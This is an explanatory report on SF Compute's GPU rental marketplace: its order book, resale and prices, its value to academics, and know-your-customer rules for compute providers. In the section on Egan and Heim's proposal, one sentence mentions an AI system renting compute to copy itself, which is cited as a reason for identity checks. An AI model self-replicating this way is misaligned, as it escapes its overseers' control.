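# What SF Compute's GPU marketplace implies for compute access and compute governance

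## How SF Compute's market for GPU clusters works

The San Francisco Compute Company, or SF Compute, runs an online market for time on AI chips. Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski founded it in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *SF Compute*, a short company profile. Customers can rent chips for anything from an hour to several years and sell back time they don't need. Most rental companies require a much longer commitment and offer no way out of it, so a market like this could open up model training to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. It also matters for the growing set of rules that only work if somebody knows who is renting large amounts of computing power and how much they use.

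### Chips, clusters and units

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. AI developers use GPUs to train and run models. SF Compute built its early business on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Eight GPUs share a server, or node. A cluster is many nodes in one place, connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together.

During training, each GPU works through its own share of the job, then has to swap results with the others over that network, the interconnect, before it can go on. This happens many thousands of times in a run, so on a slow network the chips spend much of their time waiting. SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements*, the specification for suppliers, requires about 3.2 terabits a second of interconnect for an H100 node, typically over InfiniBand, a supercomputing standard. The same node's ordinary network connection needs only 200 gigabits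 a second, a sixteenth as much.

Sellers price rented compute by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. The size of a training run has a different unit, the FLOP: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Getting from one to the other takes a peak speed and an assumption about efficiency. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable figure for a well-run job:

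989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour

At that rate, 1,024 H100s running for 30 days (about 737,000 GPU-hours) do roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The 40% already assumes a good interconnect.

### Why clusters come with year-long contracts

Companies that build clusters generally borrow to do it, and the lender wants to know who will pay the rent. Conrad explained why in 2025 on *SF Compute*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast recorded around the time CoreWeave, a large GPU rental company, went public. When a customer leaves, the owner may find no replacement, or may have to accept a much lower price because the chips have lost value. A long contract with a customer who is sure to pay removes both risks, so the lender charges less interest. By Conrad's account, CoreWeave did well by signing such contracts and mostly ignoring other customers.

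Conrad says many companies tried renting out GPUs by the month at a price high enough to cover the risk, but customers wouldn't accept it. In his illustrative example, a GPU that costs the owner $1.50 an hour rents for $5, so that early profits cover the later years, when the price has collapsed. A payroll company buys only as many ordinary servers as its website needs, but a company training models benefits from every additional GPU, so it spends its whole budget and chooses the cheapest seller. The sellers ended up with short contracts at low prices, the worst combination for getting a loan.

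Conrad is selling a product, and the clearest price comparison also comes from his company. In an early post, *Bay Bridge*, SF Compute gave the example of 1,024 H100s with InfiniBand. The company wrote that other providers would require a commitment of at least a year, for about $25 million, while SF Compute would sell a single month for about $2.5 million. That is around $2.80 per GPU-hour for the year and $3.40 for the month, so the short-term customer pays about a fifth more per hour but only a tenth as much in total.

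### How the company started

SF Compute began as a two-person startup that needed a GPU cluster for about a month to train an audio model, which the *Bay Bridge* post calls "Midjourney for music", after the image generator. Every provider insisted on a one-year contract, so the founders signed one, planning to use the cluster for one month and sublet it for the other eleven.

They could at least pay monthly, but Conrad told Latent Space that they owed about $500,000 every 30 days and had about $500,000 in the bank, so a single unsold month would have bankrupted them. A later interview, Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble, GPU Offtake*, has the same account. They kept finding tenants, then started finding them for other owners, for example by combining two customers who each wanted six months to fill the year an owner was holding out for. The list of would-be buyers and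 sellers they built up as brokers became an order book, a list of standing offers that a market can match against each other.

### One trade, from order to resale

Every contract on the market specifies a price, start time, duration, number of nodes, data-center region and instance type, according to SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025). On the current platform, a hardware code called the SKU covers the region, instance type and network type. Each SKU has its own order book, according to SF Compute's *SKUs*, so a bid for H100s with InfiniBand in one location can't match an offer of H100s that lack InfiniBand or are in another location.

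Suppose a customer wants one node for one hour, starting at five o'clock, and will pay up to $20, or $2.50 per GPU. SF Compute's *Terms of Service*, dated November 2025, require customers to pre-fund the purchase or pay by credit card, and provide for a hold on the full cost while an order is open. Under the newer, looser rules in *Orders*, SF Compute checks that the customer's balance plus any credit line covers the order, both when it is placed and when it is matched, but sets no money aside. The newer page probably describes what the software does, in which case some customers trade partly on credit.

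The order then goes to the book. If somebody is offering that node and hour for $20 or less, the trade happens at once. If not, SF Compute cancels the order, unless the customer chose to leave it standing. The order that reached the book first sets the price, so a buyer with a limit of $18 who meets a seller already waiting at $15 pays $15. Anyone with an account can see the open orders and recent trades, but not the traders' names, according to SF Compute's *Orderbook*.

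To deliver the filled order, SF Compute adds an hour to the customer's "pool", a schedule of how many nodes the customer owns, of which hardware, and when. According to SF Compute's *Instances and Pools*, the customer's virtual machine (a software-defined computer, here one per node) starts once the schedule covers the current time. When the time runs out, SF Compute shuts the machine down and the data on its disk is lost.

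Resale is the same process in reverse. SF Compute's *Sell unused compute time* gives the example of a customer with five nodes who needs only two of them over a three-day holiday. The customer offers the other three for those days, a total of 216 node-hours, at no less than $10 per node-hour. A buyer isn't guaranteed, but if everything sells at that price, the sale brings in $2,160. The seller receives this as account credits, minus a platform fee that combines a fixed amount per node-hour with a percentage. Buyers can take as little as one node for one minute. The seller can offer time from the middle of a reservation and gets the nodes back when the holiday ends.

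Under the *Terms of Service*, a customer may resell unused time only with the company's prior authorization, and a separate clause bars customers from renting out access on their own. The selling guide mentions no approval step, only that the customer must own the time and have the command-line tool, so authorization may be automatic for most accounts. Under the standard terms, a permitted resale goes through SF Compute's own order book, and the buyer and seller both have accounts with the company.

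In September 2026, SF Compute said that reselling compute earns customers back an average of 25% of what they paid. At that average, someone who buys $100,000 of compute recovers $25,000, and a rate of $4.50 per GPU-hour effectively becomes $3.375. The company gave no information about the spread around this average, which comes from a good year for sellers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that half the providers it asked for H100 and H200 clusters in spring 2026 had sold out. It had also heard of renters elsewhere splitting up their clusters and subletting the parts, so resale also happens outside SF Compute, with fewer records.

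SF Compute limits how much compute an account can reserve, but a customer can also order "callable" time beyond that limit. SF Compute immediately relists this time at a markup the customer picks, up to one and a half times the customer's own maximum price. If someone pays the markup, they take the node, and the machine running on it stops with at most a minute's warning. Callable time is therefore suitable only for jobs that can restart from a saved copy.

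### The $13 block, and why late hours get cheap

SF Compute's *How the market works*, an older documentation page, gives an example of how a market can offer short rentals when sellers dislike them. A vendor wants $13 for a block of time, and a company called ACME AI will pay $10 for part of it. The vendor won't accept that offer alone, because it would be $3 short and left with time that might never sell. Then a second customer asks for the end of the block, and the market quotes the missing $3. If the customer accepts, the vendor sells the whole block at the asking price, and neither buyer has to take all of it. The page compares this to a group purchase.

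SF Compute's market solves the problem of inventory risk, the risk that a vendor who sells one hour of GPU time won't find a buyer for the next. Because of this risk, 128 H100s for a month might cost less per GPU-hour than 16 H100s for an hour.

The platform now sets prices somewhat differently. Sellers name a minimum rate per node-hour for every piece they sell, so a late buyer can't get the remainder for less. Several buyers can still fill a block together, and a seller can insist on selling the whole block or nothing.

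Pricing also reflects the fact that an unsold GPU-hour is worth nothing once it has passed, while the owner's loan payments are the same either way. A customer reselling time has already paid for it, and since the fee can't exceed the sale price, almost any sale beats none. So the lowest price a sensible seller will take falls as the start time gets closer. SF Compute advises sellers that they can lower their price at that point. Its older pages encouraged buyers to take advantage of this by trying low bids, such as $0.25 per GPU-hour. One of them, *It's a compute market*, suggested bidding $1.50 per GPU-hour for 1,024 H100s for a day ($36,864 in total), in case somebody's code wasn't ready and they needed to sell their cluster time quickly. The cluster would provide about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP in that day.

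Conrad told Latent Space that prices fall until nearly every machine is in use, hardware faults aside. Village Global reported that during the H100 glut he saw the chips go for 40 cents an hour on his own order book, because operators who had built clusters without signing up customers first had to get rid of the time. Sellers have to cut prices themselves, since a standing offer keeps its hourly rate until the seller cancels it and lists a new one. In a shortage, buyers may well take the time long before it gets cheap, so a project planned around last-minute discounts depends on supply exceeding demand.

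### Who owns the machines

SF Compute mostly sells time on GPU clusters that other people own. In the Village Global interview, Conrad compares the company to Marriott, which manages hotels owned by others. Outside investors pay for a cluster, and SF Compute specifies the hardware, operates it, lists the time on its order book and takes a cut. *The San Francisco Compute Company*, a page by its investor DCVC, describes the same arrangement, saying that SF Compute owns no clusters and charges a small fee per transaction. Other GPU rental companies can also list idle capacity if they let SF Compute run its software on the machines. The company's homepage, *Supercomputers you can sublease*, advertises contracts ranging from one node for one hour to thousands of nodes for several years. SF Compute raised $40 million in November 2025 at a $300 million valuation, in a round co-led by DCVC and Wing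 Venture Capital.

The long contracts at the top of that range exist because lenders still want assured income. They look for "offtake", the industry's term for a long-term purchase agreement that a builder can show a financier before construction starts. Conrad thinks customers will sign one more readily if they can get out of it. He told Latent Space that a customer who cancels pays the difference between the contract price and what the time now sells for on the market, so the owner still gets the full amount. Cancelling is therefore cheap in a shortage and expensive in a glut, and the customer takes the loss if prices have crashed. This is a real improvement on having no exit, but a customer who signs a year's lease and leaves after a month can't know in advance how much they will pay in total.

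### What a customer can buy without talking to anyone

SF Compute (2026) put a rewritten command-line tool and programming interface into preview on April 7, and parts of the new platform are still unfinished. As of November, SF Compute lists placing orders and running virtual machines as generally available. Reselling, the order book view and callable orders are in public preview, so every customer can use them, but the details may change and the company's uptime guarantee doesn't apply. Reselling is in preview even though the homepage is named after it and the 2025 documentation already had a command for it.

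For large training runs, though, the interconnect is the bigger constraint. A customer can buy virtual machines from the command line in about a minute, but has to contact SF Compute's staff for bare metal (physical servers without the company's virtual-machine layer) or a managed cluster running Slurm, a program that distributes jobs among many nodes. In August 2026, only the staff-arranged clusters had InfiniBand, a fast interconnect. SF Compute promised in *GPU clusters* to offer it for virtual machines in the third quarter.

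SF Compute has partly kept this promise. In late November its *Instances* listed InfiniBand on virtual machines as "in preview". The company's list of public preview features omits it, so it may be open only to selected customers, or the list may be out of date. The 2025 documentation offered clusters of more than a thousand H100s with InfiniBand directly from the command line, which suggests that the rewrite set InfiniBand support back for a while. The supplier specification requires a fast interconnect, so the cables are probably not the obstacle. It also requires strict isolation, so that no customer can reach another's GPU memory over the shared network, which is harder to arrange when customers change by the hour.

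The GPUs that anyone can trade instantly are less useful for large training runs than their number suggests. One H100 node running for 30 days does about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the 1,024-GPU cluster does in the same time. Self-service customers aren't limited to a single node, because they can connect several over the ordinary network and some training methods work over slow links. But someone who wants to train one model on a hundred nodes needs either to get access to the InfiniBand preview or to talk to SF Compute's staff.

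## What short-term rental gives startups and academics

Research groups rarely need a large cluster all year. They spend most of their time preparing data, writing code and running small tests. Testing whether an idea still works at a larger scale might take a thousand GPUs for a few days. Many groups could pay for those days but not for the rest of the year, so the minimum purchase matters more to them than the price per GPU-hour. eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity* (2025) put the usual commitment at 12 to 36 months.

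In its early *Bay Bridge* post, SF Compute pitched its service to startups that wanted to train a large model before they had tens of millions of dollars in the bank. The company wrote that other providers wouldn't talk to these startups without a couple of months' notice and a couple of months' down payment. It also told customers with a steady need for inference (running a finished model for users) that they should probably go elsewhere, because they would pay for a fast network they didn't use.

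### Who has used it

Conrad told Latent Space that his favorite customers are graduate students attempting work that normally requires the scale of a big lab. Traditional GPU clouds don't want them, because they graduate and the spending stops. He also mentioned two startups, Standard Intelligence and Phind, and grantees of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He said these customers can't match a big lab's spending over time, but they can afford it in short bursts, or "spike-wise". One of his examples is a researcher with a $100,000 grant about to expire.

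This account comes from the seller, Conrad, who didn't want to describe the grantees' research because he was afraid of getting it wrong. Later that year he declined to give eWeek a user count, so outsiders can't tell whether academics make up a large or small share of the business. The company's homepage lists MIT, Standard Intelligence and Nous Research as partners but doesn't specify what they rented.

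Public confirmation from the customers is hard to find. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a model that learned to operate computers from a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings. The startup's earlier *An Open Base Model for Conversational Speech* describes an 8.5-billion-parameter speech model built by a team of four. Neither says whose GPUs the startup used for training. This is little reason to doubt Conrad, since few developers publish this information, as the title of Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* suggests.

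In one well-documented small project, SF Compute used one H100 node for three days to generate 30,000 hours of narrated stories in synthetic speech, which it released as a dataset. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,600 at recent prices. The project shows how much a small rental can produce, though the company was using its own node and wasn't training a model.

### What $100,000 buys

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rental transactions put the H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, the expiring $100,000 grant buys about 36,500 GPU-hours, which is 1,024 H100s for a day and a half. Using the earlier figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour:

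36,500 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

SF Compute may well charge more than the index for such a short block. The researcher could get the same total compute by spending the money on a single eight-GPU node, but the job would take 190 days, and the grant would be gone by then.

This is enough compute for serious work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. That total covers further training of an existing model for Indian languages, including more pretraining, fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. The grant would pay for roughly two-thirds of it at the H100 price. However, the total leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries, which a group with a day and a half of cluster time also has to pay for. An hour on 1,024 GPUs costs about $2,800 even if the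 code fails.

Teams also need to plan how they will use the compute. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes teams that get 100 H100s for three months, pick a model size arbitrarily and end up with a model nobody uses. Short-term rental lowers the cost of this mistake but may also tempt more teams to make it.

The grant buys only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated that one OpenAI training run, most likely for GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those ranges imply 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours, or 2,400 to 11,000 times what the grant buys. At $2.74 an hour, the run would cost about $240 million to $1.1 billion.

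GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, and clusters have grown since. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center whose capacity Epoch AI estimates at 276,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size would use up the grant's 36,500 GPU-hours in about eight minutes.

A short rental gives a small group a much larger cluster than it could otherwise use, which is valuable, but "frontier-scale" is a misleading description of it. The rental can't cover a whole frontier training run. It also doesn't provide a frontier-sized cluster for a few days, since 1,024 GPUs is less than half a percent of Colossus 1, and eWeek reported in November 2025 that SF Compute managed only several thousand GPUs in total. The company now advertises contracts for thousands of nodes, but a customer who can pay for that isn't relying on a research grant.

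### From glut to shortage

How much compute a grant buys depends heavily on when the researcher spends it. Conrad told Latent Space in spring 2025 that customers who bought one hour at a time were paying close to a dollar per GPU-hour for H100s, and sometimes 80 cents. He said there was a glut because many clusters had waited for cables, generators or data-center space, and then all came online at about the same time. Some buyers had also ordered more chips than they needed to make sure they got enough.

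An earlier version of SF Compute's website, probably from late 2025 because it advertised B300 clusters "by January", showed an average of $1.45. The lowest price on record is still the 40 cents that Conrad saw during the glut. The table shows what $100,000 would buy at each price:

| H100 price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | Time on 1,024 H100s | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40, low point in the glut (Village Global) | 250,000 | 10 days | 3.6 × 10²³ |
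| $1.45, website average (SF Compute) | 69,000 | 67 hours | 9.8 × 10²² |
| $2.74, transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 36,500 | 36 hours | 5.2 × 10²² |
| $3.53, advertised, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 28,300 | 28 hours | 4.0 × 10²² |

These prices aren't strictly comparable, and nobody could have counted on getting ten days at 40 cents. But a researcher who got them would have had more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP).

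One advantage academics have over companies is that they can often wait for lower prices. Conrad suggested that customers with long jobs could buy only when the price fell below 90 cents, which tended to happen at night, and pause the rest of the time. A doctoral student can often tolerate pauses that a company serving paying users can't. The strategy works only if the market has spare machines at night.

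Conrad also guessed, with many caveats, that the shortage would return by the winter, and by 2026 it had. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) found that only a few GPU rental companies still offered one-year contracts. Some wanted full payment in advance. Well-funded startups were renting fewer GPUs than they needed, for longer than they wanted, with start dates far in the future.

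The cause is the financing problem from the previous section. A rental company without a five-year contract from a very creditworthy customer now pays about four percentage points more in interest. In the SemiAnalysis model, that cuts the company's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. So most new clusters have a five-year tenant before they open, which leaves little capacity for anyone who wants to rent for a week.

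Renting newer chips doesn't avoid the shortage. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice as many operations per second as an H100, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its price at $9.52 per GPU-hour in late November, more than three times October's H100 price. H100 prices rose that week too.

### Why a market can't protect academics

An order book does help small customers in a shortage. A rental company that can choose its customers will choose the ones with good credit and long contracts, but a seller on SF Compute can't see who is bidding, so a graduate student can at least make an offer. The rental company and SF Compute may both want payment in advance, but the amount is much smaller for a short rental. At October's price, 1,024 H100s cost about $25 million for a year and $67,000 for a day.

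But when there are too few GPUs, the price rises until enough bidders drop out, and those with the least money drop out first, however good their projects are. A company that earns revenue from its models can bid more as that revenue grows, while an academic has a fixed sum, which a funder may have approved a year earlier when prices were much lower. SF Compute could set aside discounted hours for universities, but somebody would have to subsidize the difference from the market price.

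Resale doesn't remove this problem either. A tenant with a five-year contract can sell its idle weeks, and high prices encourage it to do so. But resale only redistributes existing GPU time, and tenants probably have fewer idle weeks to sell when compute is scarce.

The stronger hope is that markets will increase supply over time. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, argues that buyers will buy more compute if they know they can resell it, and that investors will build more if they can see prices and hedge against them. He compares this to oil, where futures trading brought in money for exploration. He also concedes that a transparent market might increase demand faster than supply and raise sellers' margins. Either way, new data centers would come too late for a researcher whose grant ends this year.

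Nvidia is trying to fix the lending problem more directly. Under the program that Nishball and colleagues describe, Nvidia guarantees a rental company a minimum income for about six years and takes a share of anything above it. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating, so the rental company can sign short contracts. This should increase the supply of short rentals, but they won't be cheap. In the analysts' example, a GB300 chip rents for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract, against about $4 on a fixed six-year one. Part of the gap reflects an expected fall in prices, but the premium is far larger than the 20% that SF Compute once charged for renting by the month instead of the year.

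Conrad doesn't promise equal access. He told Village Global that the company will never say it is going to "democratize compute", and accurately summed up its business as "We sell GPUs. We rent them to you." He was objecting to hype in general rather than conceding a point about academics.

### University and public clusters

Universities allocate GPUs by other means, and they don't have many. Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale* reports 248 H100s for more than 190 research groups. An even split would give each group about 11,400 GPU-hours a year, so the $100,000 grant buys roughly three years of one group's share. In practice the split is uneven, and one Stanford lab used the cluster to train a model with 32 billion parameters. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes a university machine with 108 H100s, all of which would have to run for two weeks to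 match the GPU-hours the grant buys.

UCSF's *Infrastructure Success Stories* describes a team at the University of California, San Francisco, whose model needed eight to ten months of continuous training on a system with few GPUs. The team's leader described nearly two years of struggling before the university built a proper GPU cluster. This is one account, from a page promoting the new cluster, but a short rental could shorten that kind of delay.

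Governments can offer more. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers access to public supercomputers and compute donated by companies. The Department of Energy also has its own supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model trained on 4,096 of Frontier's AMD GPUs, in 21 segments of up to 12 hours each. If every segment ran its full length, the training used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, four times what the grant buys. That much computation on rented H100s would cost around $400,000 at October's price.

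The team had to fit its work to the machine it was given. It wrote its own communication code to get around a fault in the AMD interconnect, and trained whenever the scheduler had room. But it didn't have to outbid anyone, and a rise in rental prices wouldn't have reduced its allocation. However, researchers have to apply for public compute and wait. Somebody with $100,000 to spend before the end of the month may not have time for that. Short-term rental suits them well, unless the price has doubled since they wrote the budget.

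## Identity checks on people who rent compute

Sellers on SF Compute's order book can't see who is buying, so only SF Compute can identify the buyer. Governments care who rents compute because the US restricts who may buy advanced AI chips, and a company that can't buy them may still be able to rent them. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have followed for decades, would make compute providers establish who their customers are and sometimes who owns them.

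### The gap between buying and renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this applies even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. But when somebody in Shanghai rents a GPU in Texas, the chip stays there, and the Bureau doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

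The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau regulate this kind of access through licenses and penalties. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late July, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, described the bill as still moving through Congress. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentioned only the House vote, so the bill had apparently not become law by then. A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

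The Bureau has meanwhile narrowed the gap without Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, restricts the supply of chips to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data center or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100:

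989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

The rule's threshold is based on capacity rather than hours, so renting a 1,024-GPU cluster to a Chinese company seems to cross it even if the rental lasts a day. An overseas operator therefore has to know where its customers are headquartered. But the rule's summary mentions only overseas data centers, so the rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company renting GPUs inside the United States.

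### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a way to address this gap and give the government more warning of advances in AI generally. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, arguing that a provider can see how much compute a customer rents and end their access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

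The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total training compute, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the best models of the time. A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the earlier conversion rate, 1,024 H100s would take about 19 months to reach that total, so hardly any of the short rentals in this market would come close.

The government would review the threshold regularly. It might need to lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute, and could raise it if society got better at handling the risks. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate each customer's total compute use without looking at any code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

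For customers above the threshold, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and a general description of what the compute was for. It would also look into anyone subleasing the compute, "where relevant". It would keep records of the customers it accepted and refused, and report those who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include appearing on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. The government could order a provider to pause or stop service.

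An unusual reason to check that customers are real legal entities, added in a footnote, is that an AI system trying to copy itself might rent the compute to do so.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. They also expect that anyone who wants thousands of networked GPUs will have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would know about the order in advance. On SF Compute, this is still mostly true of large InfiniBand clusters, but not of virtual machines.

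### The Commerce Department's 2024 rule

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require cloud providers to check many more customers, but only those with a foreign connection. It is based on two presidential orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, directed the department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report large AI training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

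Under the proposal, a provider must first establish whether the customer and all of its "beneficial owners" are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or exercises substantial control over it. If all of them are US persons, the rule requires nothing more.

The proposal covers a Californian startup's account if its founder lives in Toronto, isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, and owns 30% of the shares. If instead five foreigners living abroad own 15% each, they hold three-quarters of the company but none meets the 25% ownership test. The provider would then have to decide whether one of them has substantial control, a term the proposal doesn't define. The same problem arises with the American subsidiary of a large Chinese company, because the subsidiary counts as a US person and its parent may have no individual shareholder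 with close to 25%.

The provider must collect foreign customers' and owners' names, addresses and contact details, the source of payment and the places where the customer will use the service. It must also record the IP addresses used to manage the account, with dates and times. It must verify the customer's identity before opening the account, through documents, other methods or both. It keeps the records for two years after the account closes or was last used, and certifies its identification program to the department every year.

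These checks apply to rentals of any size, and even to free trials. A foreign customer who wanted one node for one minute would need the same verification as one who wanted a thousand nodes.

The requirement to report training is narrower and applies only when a provider knows that a foreign person's transaction has resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provider then has 15 days to report the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the developer protects the finished model from theft. The proposal leaves the technical definition of such a model to later rules. A provider that breaks the rules could be fined $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and willful offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

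The department doesn't seem to have finalized the rule. In March 2025, 14 months after publication, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed. That is the last clear record of its status, so it was probably still pending in December 2026, though the department may have quietly withdrawn it. Either way, the proposal isn't binding on providers.

### California's attempt to include domestic customers

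California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large AI models, would have applied to American customers too. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, generally one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep access records, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

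The bill would hardly have affected SF Compute. It defined a computing cluster as one capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at the usual training precision, or half that at a lower precision. SF Compute managed several thousand GPUs in late 2025. Rules aimed at frontier training can exempt a marketplace of this size, but the Commerce proposal would apply to it from its first foreign customer.

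### Who checks the buyer in a resale

Suppose company A reserves 1,024 H100s for a month and doesn't need the second week. Company B, which is foreign, wants it. The week comes to about 172,000 GPU-hours, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly four-fifths of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The sale can happen through SF Compute's order book, or A can simply give B access to the machines in return for payment. No source applies the Commerce proposal to SF Compute, but its definitions suggest these results:

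| How B gets the week | Who has an account with the operator | Who would have to identify B |
|---|---|---|
| SF Compute's order book | A and B | SF Compute |
| Private sublease, A is American | A only | A, as a provider itself |
| Private sublease, A is foreign | A only | A, under a program the operator must ensure exists |

On the order book, B is SF Compute's own customer, so SF Compute would have to verify B's identity before opening B's account. A wouldn't need to know anything about B. It's less clear whether selling through the book would make a foreign A a "foreign reseller". The definition covers someone who opened an account to provide compute to others, and A opened its account to train a model. A customer who bought time mainly to resell it would be a harder case.

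In a private sublease, the operator's records show A using its cluster as usual. If A is American, the proposal seems to make A a provider too, because it covers any US person who offers this kind of service. A would need a written identification program and would have to certify it to the Commerce Department before taking a foreign customer. A could adopt the original operator's program, by agreement, instead of writing one. That is a lot to expect from a startup subletting a spare week, and many wouldn't know they had become cloud providers. SF Compute's founders were in A's position when they sublet most of their first cluster.

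If A is foreign, the operator has to ensure that A runs such a program, report on it every year, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that A hasn't fixed its failings. This works for an established reseller with a contract, but not when A has told nobody about the sublease. The operator might notice logins from a new country, but those could also come from A's own employees traveling.

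Other companies often own the clusters on SF Compute's market, so it is unclear which company counts as the provider. In one of the proposal's examples, a company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment in somebody else's building, and the company dealing with the customer has to report the run. By that logic, the duty would probably fall on SF Compute, which runs the machines and deals with the customers, while the cluster's owner could know nothing about them.

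### SF Compute's own terms

Under SF Compute's *Terms of Service*, customers make most of the promises about identity. Everyone who uses a company's account must submit their own application, and nobody may share a login. Customers also warrant that they aren't in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea, or in Russia, Belarus or Venezuela. They must not be on a US restricted-party list, such as the Entity List of foreign companies that face special export restrictions, or be owned by or acting for anyone who is.

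China isn't among the countries named, so a Chinese company that was on no list and had no such owner could truthfully agree to the terms. This is consistent with US export controls, which mostly don't cover rentals. Under a separate clause, the company offers the marketplace only as US export law permits, so any new restriction on remote access would apply without changing the terms. The ban on privately renting out access prohibits A's sublease, but the company can't detect violations from the ban alone.

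SF Compute commits to much less. New customers have to complete an "onboarding process", which the terms don't describe. Under SF Compute's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company "may" collect a person's birth date and tax number, or a business's tax number and place of formation, to comply with the law before granting access. It may also check UN and US sanctions lists. The policy doesn't mention beneficial owners or identity documents, though its list of information the company may collect isn't exhaustive. If no law requires an identity check, the policy doesn't commit the company to one. The company also reserves the right to monitor use and to suspend anyone it reasonably believes has broken the terms.

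An outsider can't tell from either document whether, in practice, SF Compute asks a new customer for a passport or only a working credit card, or how often it turns people away. The terms also disclaim any warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of customers. This is mainly protection against lawsuits, and SF Compute may check people carefully while refusing to guarantee the result. But when A sells its week on the order book, it gets no assurance about who the buyer is.

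### Costs, privacy and evasion

Identity checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They argue that their own scheme's threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers, which can afford the checks. This is a good defense of their scheme, but it doesn't apply to the Commerce proposal, which has no such threshold for identity checks. At October's H100 price, renting a node for an hour costs about $22, and SF Compute keeps only a fee from that. It could easily lose money verifying a foreign customer who buys one hour and never returns.

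Identity checks are much less of a burden for regular customers, because the provider verifies an account rather than each trade. The Commerce proposal also lets providers fit their programs to their size, and offers exemptions to those with good measures against abuse. Egan and Heim suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. That seems better than either approach alone for a marketplace with many small buyers.

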